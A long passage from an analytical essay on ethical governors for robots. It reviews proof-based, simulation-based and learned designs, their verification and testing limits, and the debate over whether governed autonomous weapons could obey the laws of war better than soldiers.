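The claims also call for different methods. Code and constraints are both formal, so a mathematician can try to prove that the code obeys the constraints. No proof can show that a constraint matches an intention nobody has written down exactly, so people have to check the constraint against cases. Only measurements taken where the robot will work can show how often its inputs are true.

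### Acting only on proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot perform an action only if it can prove in a deontic logic chosen by humans that the action is permissible. The paper favors proof over testing because a program that has passed every trial so far can still fail the next one.

People first choose an ethical code and translate it into the logic. They then add general truths, such as how moments in time are ordered, and facts about the place, such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot may perform action a only if

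code, general truths, local facts ⊢ permitted(a)

where ⊢ means that the statement on the right has a proof from the statements on the left.

Bringsjord and colleagues compare four codes using the example of an intensive care unit with two robots. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and R2 looks after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the painkiller to save money. A harsh code requires R1 to end the life support, and an extended version also requires R2 to delay the painkiller. A humane code forbids R2 from delaying the painkiller, and an extended version also forbids R1 from ending the life support.

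With "end" for ending the life support and "delay" for delaying the painkiller, the proof for the extended humane code runs roughly as follows:

1. The extended humane code is in force.
2. Under this code, R1 ought to see to it that ¬end.
3. The code includes the shorter humane code, under which R2 ought to see to it that ¬delay.
4. The robots do what they ought to do.
5. Therefore ¬end and ¬delay, which is the best of the four possible outcomes.

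No such proof exists for the other three codes. Under the shorter humane code, for instance, the second patient gets the painkiller, but nothing prevents R1 from switching off the life support. This kind of check can reveal a gap in a code before anyone installs it.

However, the fourth line is an assumption. The proof shows what follows if the robots obey, so engineers would need separate evidence that the software in the ward does. The proof also depends on the local facts being correct. If the hospital's database lists the wrong patient as needing the painkiller, the robot can construct a valid proof that it is permitted to give that patient the drug.

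When the software cannot reach a verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues want the robot to stop acting while a team of people resolves the question. This is a sensible default for R1, whose patient stays on life support in the meantime. But if R2 stops to look for a proof, its patient waits for the painkiller, a delay that the humane code forbids.

The search may also take a long time. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A robot that has searched for a minute without success may therefore be unable to tell whether it will find a proof in another second or whether none exists. The logic in the hospital example is simpler, and a search in it always ends, though not necessarily soon. Bringsjord and colleagues accepted that richer logics would be slow, but they estimated that a robot would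 need no more than four million formulas, which they thought existing software could handle fast enough. Arkin's prototype largely avoids the problem because evaluating its propositional logic is quick and takes a predictable amount of time.

A more serious difficulty arises when people break the rules. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate it with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s mean that the surgeon Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and t that he tells the patient he is going to do so:

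1. O(s): Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: Jones does not operate.

All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital. In standard deontic logic, though, the first two imply O(t) and the last two imply O(¬t), which is a contradiction. After one surgeon's failure, a robot using this logic could therefore prove that every action was permissible, including switching off the life support, just as it could with the conflicting orders about the mortar. Logicians have developed deontic logics that can handle duties arising from broken duties, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them for machines.

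### Keeping a person out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a governor that predicts what will happen after each action. Its central component, the consequence engine, simulates the robot's possible next actions together with the movements of anyone nearby. A second component scores the results for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole:

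| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision. This governor scores standing still like any other action, so unlike the one Arkin designed for weapons, it can make the robot intervene.

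The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One e-puck, A, had the consequence engine. Another, H, played the person. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The prediction cycle ran twice a second, leaving half a second for each round of simulation. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round could cover 300 seconds of movement, enough to simulate 30 different actions for 10 seconds each.

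When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, drove into H's path and made H turn away, and it succeeded in every run. Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs there were, and the number matters. If a robot has succeeded in all of n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

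(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 33 runs without a failure, the governor's true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the cases that arise in use.

The last trial added a second "person", H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them 19 times (about 58 per cent), including both 3 times (9 per cent). In the other 14 runs it saved neither. Its scores favoured neither H nor H2, so it tried to reach both and arrived too late. Its successes came from chance variations in where and when the robots started, which made A detect one danger slightly before the other.

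The code followed its scores correctly, and a camera system around the arena gave it accurate positions. The fault was in the scoring, which didn't reflect what anyone would want the robot to do, which is to pick one person and save them. Breaking ties with a coin toss would probably have worked better. The designers could easily have missed the flaw in the scoring if they had stopped after testing with one person.

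These trials were unusual because they used physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and they described most earlier work as theoretical or, like Arkin's, based on simulation. The trials still left out much of the real task. A laptop did the predicting, the cameras did most of the sensing, and the engineers had programmed the hole's position into the simulation. If a second hole had opened, A would not have detected it. People on foot also don't move steadily in a straight line until something gets in their way.

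### What the 2015 verification proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification to a consequence engine of this kind. They used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Model checking can therefore cover cases that a tester watching 33 runs might miss, provided that the number of possible runs is finite and manageable.

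The physical arena has no finite list of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in Java, which their model checker could analyse. They modelled the arena as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of the two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The original e-puck had added up weighted scores, but the new engine applied strict priorities. It kept the actions that caused the least harm to humans and then, among those, the ones that caused the least harm to the robot. From what remained, the robot chose the action that took it closest to its goal.

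The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes they did. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property for each human h. With □ for "always" and B for "the robot's records contain the statement that", their explanation of it amounts to:

□[(B danger(h) ∧ B path(h)) → □¬B fallen(h)]

Once the robot has recorded that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never records that the human has fallen in.

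A second program calculated probabilities for the same model. The first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest safe square to its goal. From there the hole lay between it and the second human, so it had no safe path to that human. Both results are consistent with the proof because the property covers only cases where the robot has a safe path, but someone who read only the theorem might think the second human was well protected.

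Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without any arena. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four predicted results: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and the model checker explored them all. In every combination, the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. It selected an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative was predicted to put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

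This is strong evidence that the engine's code follows its order of priorities. It rests on several assumptions:

- The proof is about the Java version, not the program that controlled the e-pucks.
- The engine's predictions are correct. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge and the person keeps walking, the engine may choose wrongly without violating any of the theorems.
- Somebody has already chosen the right priorities. The language cannot express, for example, that a robot may come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.
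- Looking one action ahead is enough.

The case of the second human shows what is wrong with the last assumption. The engine allowed the move to the far corner because it harmed nobody, but the move left the robot unable to help a moment later.

### Judging more than one act

Looking only at the next action is a weakness of Arkin's governor too, and in 2026 a group led from Soonchunhyang University in South Korea proposed to judge whole courses of behaviour instead. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, describe a filter that sits between a robot's controller and its actuators and adjusts each action just enough to reduce violations. Each rule has a measure of how badly an action breaks it, and V(u) is the weighted sum of these measures for action u. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter selects the u that minimises

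(u − u₀)² + η × V(u)

where η sets the strength of the correction. The filter also keeps a running total of violations, called "mechanical guilt". An extended version of the formula adds up expected violations over several future steps, which might have kept Dennis and colleagues' robot out of the far corner.

Batzorig and colleagues prove that V is zero exactly when an action breaks no rule, and that a stronger penalty on future violations never increases the expected total. They do not prove that the filter always brings V down to zero. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 3 metres per second where the limit is 1, and V is the excess speed. With η = 2, the filter chooses the speed u that minimises (u − 3)² + 2(u − 1), which is 2 and still breaks the limit. The robot slows to 1 only if η is at least 4. A partial correction may be acceptable for speed, but a missile is either fired or not,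 so a designer would have to go back to a firm prohibition for lethal force.

In their main test, four simulated robots crossed a shared space to reach separate goals, over 200 episodes with each version of the filter:

| Rules in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Rules for each robot alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also rules for each pair | 3.1% | 92.2% |
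| Also a rule for the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rules for pairs, so the experiment is good evidence that governors should consider robots together, which would matter for several armed aircraft over one town. It is weaker evidence that they should judge behaviour over time. Every episode was simulated, and Batzorig and colleagues leave trials with physical robots and direct comparison with ethical governors to future work.

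### Checking the mission before launch

A force can also check the whole plan for problems before the robot leaves harbour. The US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has developed a method for this, which Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*.

Planners write the mission as a graph of goals, such as "search area A" or "take a sample". Three arrows can lead out of each goal. The robot follows one if it succeeds, another if it fails permanently, and the third if it detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The separate arrow for constraints is useful because the right response to an impending violation often differs from the response to a broken engine. A robot that can't take its sample might go home, while one that finds a hospital ship in its search area might need to keep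 clear and call its commander.

Software then translates the graph into an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. The two central relations are that a vehicle can carry out a particular goal and that it can recognize when a particular constraint is about to be breached. From these, a reasoning program can prove that the vehicles are capable of the mission, that no possible path through the graph leads them to ignore a constraint, and that at least one path might achieve the goals. Planners can also include a constraint that requires the robot to consult a human before using lethal force.

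Officers can read the plan and check whether it expresses what they meant. Its structure follows the division of work on a naval vessel, from the captain's decisions down to an order such as "left rudder 30 degrees". But Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise a coming breach. The ontology records that ability as a statement that somebody has entered. If an engineer wrongly states that a drone can identify hospital ships, the proof still succeeds, but the drone never takes the branch of the plan that would have protected the ship.

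The ontology language, OWL, caused a further problem because it does not treat missing facts as false. Suppose a rule requires every constraint to have a vehicle that can identify breaches of it, and the planners forget to assign one. The reasoning program may infer that some unnamed vehicle with this ability must exist, rather than report the mistake. It may also infer that two entries with different names are the same object. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring a different language to avoid such results. The school has tested its underwater robots at sea, but the trials the researchers mention concerned how to control the robots, not the ethical checks.

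Checks made before launch cannot account for what a robot will learn afterwards or which other machines it will meet. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, recommends also monitoring the agent while it runs. Monitoring covers what actually happens, but somebody must still specify what to look for, and Costantini cites a warning that this is the biggest obstacle to using such monitors successfully.

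### A governor that learns to recognise danger

Most builders of governors have avoided the question of how to ensure that the inputs are accurate. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), a survey of implemented systems, reports that the published case studies either use very simple methods to interpret a situation or are given the interpretation. For example, a model checker verified that ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft, selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other plans are worse, but the plans ETHAN receives are already labelled with the principles they violate.

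Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, tried to learn the labels from examples. Their governor is for a robot arm that works near people. A small language model reads a written description of the next task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor turns this into a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

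Here m is the larger of the two probabilities (safe and unsafe), so 1 − m measures the model's uncertainty, and v is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a set threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

All three terms come from p, so the uncertainty terms change the scale of R without adding information. When there are only two categories, R rises whenever p rises, so any threshold for R has the same effect as some threshold for p alone. R also cannot go above about 0.7, even when the model assigns danger a probability of 1. An engineer who assumed that the scale ran to 1 and set the threshold at 0.8 would have disabled the governor.

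The model learned from ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of everyday behaviour that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, with a fifth of the examples held back for validation. The reported results cover 2,782 descriptions:

| | Model predicted acceptable | Model predicted unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually acceptable** | 1,173 | 324 |
| **Actually unacceptable** | 419 | 866 |

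The model was right in about 73 per cent of cases, but it missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or almost a third. During training, its error fell steadily on the examples it learned from but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the others, which usually means a model is memorising examples instead of learning a general pattern. The model produced more missed dangers than false alarms, so the governor does not fit Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of it as a conservative safety filter.

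Tests of the complete governor used simulated task descriptions, without a physical arm. The governor reads text and has no view of the workbench, so it would give a description such as "move the knife to the tray" the same score whether or not somebody's hand was on the tray. The symbolic part that decides what the arm does is a single comparison with a threshold, which engineers could verify in minutes. The training examples now determine the answers to the hard questions, and nobody can inspect those answers as a list of rules.

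### Asking people whether the rules are right

Arkin's governor for Parkinson's patients and their caregivers let researchers ask ordinary people about its rules. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, and a caregiver may then misread a patient's blank expression as coldness, which harms the relationship. Shim and Arkin designed a robot that steps in to protect the dignity of both people in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*.

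The governor has two stages. The first turns signs such as raised voices into logical statements, and the second applies if-then rules to select a spoken intervention or a gesture. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that triggers include the patient or the caregiver starting to yell or to leave the room. A related component models emotions and is meant to keep the caregiver's empathy high enough, and the patient's shame and embarrassment low enough, that the robot needs only subtle cues.

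To evaluate the governor, the researchers recorded a humanoid robot programmed to intervene in staged situations. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that they showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, interviewed them about whether the robot's responses were appropriate, and used the answers to improve the rules and behaviours. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the team planned to make the robot's appeal for calm less accusatory and to add physiological data so it could detect emotions better.

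An interview of this kind tests whether the rules express what people want. Wording that seemed fine to an engineer may offend a 70-year-old, and a model checker would not detect that. But interviews with people who watched a staged quarrel on video cannot show whether the robot would recognise a real one, or whether an angry couple would listen to it. In early 2017 Arkin told Weng that the team had not yet taken the work to people with Parkinson's but hoped to do so in the project's final year. He also said that the hard part was recognising when somebody, particularly the patient, was losing their dignity. The disease makes that harder, because a robot with a camera may misread the patient's stiff face, as the caregiver does.

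Arkin answers the larger problem by keeping the task narrow. He told Weng that his group never tried to capture all the laws of war, only those relevant to a particular operation such as clearing a building, and that they built the military prototype to prove a concept, not for use in the field. This is good advice for anyone who needs evidence, because a narrow task leaves fewer cases to prove things about and test. But even a narrow task can be hard, such as clearing a building where families may be hiding.

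### Measuring how hard a case is

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has set up a programme to compare such cases. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military situation and for an autonomous system's readiness to operate in it. In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA 2024). The programme does not build autonomous systems. It is meant to produce an "ethical autonomy language" for testers to evaluate how difficult a scenario is, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*.

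Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the idea with Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that officials now widely use to judge how mature a technology is. Keller says the programme will last 24 months, so it would finish around the end of 2026 if work began when DARPA announced the contracts. The announcements describe what the benchmarks should measure but do not report scores for any weapon or governor.

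One difficulty is representing doubt. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that doubt is more like probability, and that it "explodes computationally really quickly". If a robot is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a truck carries soldiers or whether a school is open, there are more than a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. Arkin's prototype avoids this problem only because it discards the doubt before applying its constraints.

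A measure of difficulty would still be valuable, because a test score means little without one. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios in which 990 show a lone tank in a desert and 10 show fighters among civilians. A governor that handled every tank correctly and every mixed crowd wrongly would score 99 per cent. Testers who graded the scenarios by difficulty could report the two results separately. They would first have to agree on the right answer to each scenario, and even experienced officers and lawyers might disagree about how to respond to a mortar that is shelling a squad from beside a hospital.

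## Would governed robots obey the law better than soldiers?

A benchmark score for a governor would mean more beside a score for soldiers in the same scenarios, because Arkin never claimed that robots would make no mistakes. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that an imperfect robot would still save civilian lives if it broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do in comparable circumstances. His argument runs:

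1. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough for it to matter.
2. Fear, anger and the desire for revenge are among the causes.
3. A robot has no such emotions and need not protect itself.
4. Engineers can write the law as constraints, and a governor can enforce them.
5. Governed robots could therefore commit fewer violations than soldiers.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin predicted that robots would eventually reach this standard, "but not soon and not easily".

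### What soldiers told the Army in 2006

Arkin's main evidence for the first premise is the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a survey of American troops in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. Commanders in Iraq wanted to improve ethics training, so for the first time the team asked troops how they treated civilians and whether they would report a comrade for mistreating one.

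About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances, such as to save a comrade's life.

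Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give more detailed figures for the soldiers, along with those from a second survey a year later:

| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or cursing non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
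| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of their unit "modifying" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Members of their unit ignoring the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

Published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. According to Arkin, 45 per cent did not agree that they would, which implies that 55 per cent would. HuffPost reported at the time that a little more than half would. Warner and colleagues put the share who would at 44 per cent, which leaves 56 per cent who would not commit themselves to reporting.

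Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, defended the troops in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007). She attributed their answers to their anger after seeing friends killed, and said they had not acted on such thoughts. That may be true of the soldiers who approved of torture, but one in ten respondents said they had mistreated civilians.

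According to HuffPost, officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the sample was not typical of the whole force. This probably raised the figures, while some respondents' reluctance to admit misconduct probably lowered them.

A bigger problem for Arkin's comparison is that the published results contain no rate of unlawful killing. His governor checks only lethal force, so its record would have to be compared with the soldiers' record of unlawful shots, and the number of soldiers who have kicked somebody is a poor substitute. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the killing of non-combatants. Those figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so 100 men who saw the same murder would all be counted.

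The survey is also a poor baseline because it covered American troops fighting insurgents among civilians in Iraq. Arkin (2015) recommends using autonomous weapons in high-intensity wars between states, and not in counterinsurgencies, so that they seldom encounter civilians. Soldiers in such wars also encounter fewer civilians, so they may commit fewer violations than the troops in Iraq did. A fair test would compare robots with soldiers on the same missions.

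None of this makes the soldiers' record good. Arkin needs only to claim that violations happen often enough to be worth preventing, and the survey supports that claim. However, it does not establish the violation rate that a robot would have to improve on.

### Ninety minutes of film clips

After the survey's 2007 results showed little change, the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a training programme, a cheaper remedy than robots. Officers showed their immediate subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led a discussion of what the soldiers on screen should have done. The subordinates then taught the next rank down. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

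Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

The comparison had no untrained group from the same months, so a change in the fighting could explain some of the improvement. Soldiers who had recently discussed misconduct with their officers also knew which answers the officers wanted. Even so, the results count against Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in combat, even with training. Soldiers' conduct can change, and an army that can afford armed robots can also afford to train soldiers with film clips. Arkin could reply that 5 per cent is still too many, and that a robot does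 not need its constraints explained again after a difficult month.

### Soldiers who hold their fire

The 2006 survey provides some evidence for the second premise. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the best predictors of unethical conduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it after they controlled for combat. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that battlefield conditions make people more likely to commit violations.

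Emotion is only part of the explanation. Arkin also lists unclear orders, weak leadership, pressure to produce a high body count and the lack of a clearly defined enemy as causes. A robot could receive unclear orders too. Other civilians die because someone calmly decides that killing them would be useful, for instance to punish a village or frighten a region into submission. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build it in, but the commanders who think this way would also write the robot's orders.

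*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that people kill systematically when authority approves the killing, routine makes it ordinary and the victims no longer seem fully human, and that autonomous weapons strengthen all three conditions. On this view, removing anger from the decision to fire may also remove some of the discomfort that makes people stop. The argument is plausible for a large targeting operation run from an office. It applies less well to a frightened patrol, because routine is not the problem there.

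Emotions also restrain soldiers. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, had no written rule for this situation, but he landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and got the survivors out.

Arkin replies that a robot can refuse too, and would do so every time a constraint applied, whereas most of the men at My Lai did not behave like Thompson. That is an advantage if the constraints and labels are right. But the soldiers had expected to find only enemy fighters in the village. If planners had entered that belief in a governor's database, the governor might have allowed the shots.

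Arkin reports some evidence of a more general reluctance to kill. In US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how the interviewer, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at such figures. In a Korean War study, half the pilots of F-86 fighters never fired their guns. Arkin cites these findings to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but they also suggest that human armies are restrained by a reluctance to kill that robots would lack.

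A soldier's reluctance to kill often protects people whom the law does not. Walzer retells a story by the poet Robert Graves, who saw a German soldier taking a bath during the First World War and did not like the idea of shooting a naked man. The German was a lawful target, and a governor with an order to engage enemy soldiers would have allowed the shot. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man. Soldiers do show mercy, but not reliably, and a robot could obey the law better than Graves's army while sparing fewer people.

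### A machine with nothing to lose

A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching driver is a bomber may fire because waiting could kill him, but a robot has no life to protect and can wait. Arkin says a robot could follow the doctor's rule of first doing no harm instead of "shoot first, ask questions later." This is probably his best argument, since it depends on a physical fact about robots and not on progress in artificial intelligence.

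The advantage of a robot not needing to protect itself shrinks in practice. If the robot is expensive, its owner has a reason to protect it, and commanders could add a rule of engagement telling it to protect itself. Arkin also wants robots to fight alongside soldiers, who may die while a robot confirms its target.

He adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed that a fighter was descending to attack them, although the ship's equipment showed the aircraft climbing. A governor reading the altitude directly would not have made that mistake, but a system that could only warn the crew might also have prevented it.

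The same point applies to self-protection. Someone who operates an armed drone from another continent is in no more danger than the drone, so the fair comparison may be between an autonomous robot and a remote operator. Arkin points out that remote operators have also killed civilians unlawfully or carelessly, and that distance can produce "numbed killing", in which they lose their sense that the targets are people. That is a reason to help the operator, but it doesn't show that removing the operator would help more.

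An army could put a governor between the operator and the weapon. Suppose an operator would wrongly approve attacks on 2 of every 100 civilians whom the sensors picked out, and a governor would wrongly clear 5 of every 100. If their errors were independent, both would fail together at a rate of

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one civilian in 1,000. If the operator came to trust the governor and approved whatever it cleared, the rate would rise to 5 in 100, worse than the operator alone. The combination therefore works only if the operator keeps making a separate judgement, which takes time and training.

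Arkin has moved some way towards such designs. In 2015 he welcomed research on ethical advisory systems for human soldiers and suggested smarter cruise missiles that would decide when not to fire. His case for full autonomy then rests mainly on speed and communications, because a person may be too slow to judge a shot and an enemy can jam a radio link. These are military reasons for removing the operator, and they would support the humanitarian case only if the alternative were a soldier on the spot or a cruder weapon.

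Arkin also proposes using robots as witnesses. A robot in a squad could record and report misconduct, and its presence might discourage people from breaking the rules. It would need a camera for this, but not a gun. Arkin (2020) was still making this case in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, eleven years after the prototype. The proposal addresses the survey's finding that many soldiers would not report a comrade, although the army would have to preserve recordings that embarrassed it.

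### Human Rights Watch's answer

The fourth premise, that a governor can enforce the law, faces all the difficulties of perception and proportionality. In *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, Human Rights Watch judged that such mechanisms would not be enough. It concluded that a fully autonomous robot could not comply with distinction, proportionality and military necessity, even with software that analysed combat situations quantitatively or "strong AI" that tried to mimic human thought. It called for a ban before anyone built such weapons.

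Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, rejected that conclusion. He opened his reply with the old saying that a sword is a tool in the killer's hands. On that view, a court should ask whether a commander used an autonomous weapon lawfully, as it would with a bomb. A weapon that failed in a town might still be lawful in a desert.

Arkin objects that declaring a technology impossible does not make it so. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and he lists supersonic aircraft, space stations and self-driving cars as technologies that people went on to build. Human Rights Watch (2016) answered critics who were content for compliance to be "theoretically achievable". It argued that better sensors and processing would not be enough to judge human intentions, and that it would be unwise to proceed assuming that machines would learn to do so.

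The two sides are partly answering different questions. Human Rights Watch's claim that robots cannot comply with the law is a forecast, and one successful design on a narrow mission would refute it. Arkin's examples show that engineers sometimes overcome doubts, but not that they will overcome this one. Policy depends more on who should bear the risk in the meantime, and here Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, because the civilians who would be exposed to an unproven weapon get no say in whether to try it.

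Arkin also uses one of Human Rights Watch's own positions against it. The organisation had urged armies to use precision-guided weapons in cities because they spare civilians. If robots could do the same, he argues, there might be a similar moral duty to use them. The parallel holds only in part, because a precision-guided bomb more accurately hits a target that a person has chosen, while an autonomous robot also chooses the target.

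### More attacks at a lower price

Even if every premise held, the number of violations would depend on how often armies used robots. Let N be the number of attacks and r the share that are unlawful. The number of unlawful attacks is

V = N × r

Suppose soldiers would make 1,000 attacks and 2 per cent were unlawful. That would be 20 violations. If robots halved the rate to 1 per cent but made attacks so cheap and safe that the army carried out 3,000, there would be 30 violations. Lawful attacks can kill civilians too, so civilian deaths would probably rise with the number of attacks.

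N could rise if governments went to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers would die, or if commanders in an existing war attacked targets they would not have risked a soldier's life for. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections to his work and says there are good answers to it. He also lists faster, cheaper and longer missions among the attractions of robots for the military, and these features would raise N.

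Advocates of robots can reply that the objection applies to every invention that protects soldiers, including body armour and remotely piloted drones, and few people want to ban armour. Governments might also use force that puts fewer soldiers at risk to stop a massacre they would otherwise have allowed. Both points are fair and make the size of the effect uncertain, but the calculation still has to include N, which a shot-by-shot comparison of robots and soldiers leaves out.

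### Asaro's argument that the error rate is beside the point

The philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would object to a robot that made no errors at all. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends an international prohibition, which he bases on human rights and on humanitarian principles that he takes to be legal as well as moral. According to the abstract of Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, the laws of war contain an implicit requirement for human judgement. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly:

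1. Distinction, proportionality and military necessity require an attacker to judge whether a killing is justified.
2. Only a human being can make that judgement.
3. A machine may produce the same answer that a good judge would have given, but it has not judged.
4. A killing that a machine alone has decided therefore fails the requirement, even if the target was lawful.

Even if a program could predict juries' verdicts with 99.9 per cent accuracy, many people would object to sending someone to prison on its output, because a defendant is owed a hearing by people who can understand what a conviction means. Asaro thinks that someone facing death is owed at least as much, and writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022). Human Rights Watch similarly objects that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and reduces its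 targets to data points.

Kahn finds the premises intuitive but looks for an alternative to an outright ban. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a colleague of Noel Sharkey at Sheffield, also opposes relying on dignity alone. She writes that the concept is ambiguous and that other weapons compromise dignity too, so opponents of autonomous weapons would do better to use several arguments.

Existing weapons make the first step harder to defend. A mortar crew firing at map coordinates never considers the individuals who will die there, and neither does someone laying a mine. Asaro could answer that the crew chose the place and the moment, but so does a commander who sends a robot to destroy tanks in one valley for the next hour. The treaty doesn't say how specific the human decision has to be.

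If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a battle and governed robots would kill 50, Asaro's principle would still require the army to send the soldiers. The principle is meant to protect considered human judgement, but a villager shot by a panicking 19-year-old has hardly received that. Asaro may still be right that people should make some decisions whatever the consequences, as most of us believe about juries. But he has to defend the extra deaths openly, and Arkin is entitled to press him on them.

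The objection does not apply to governors themselves. Asaro's principle rules out a robot that fires on its own authority, but it permits a device that can only block shots a person has ordered, because the device's only decision is to spare somebody.

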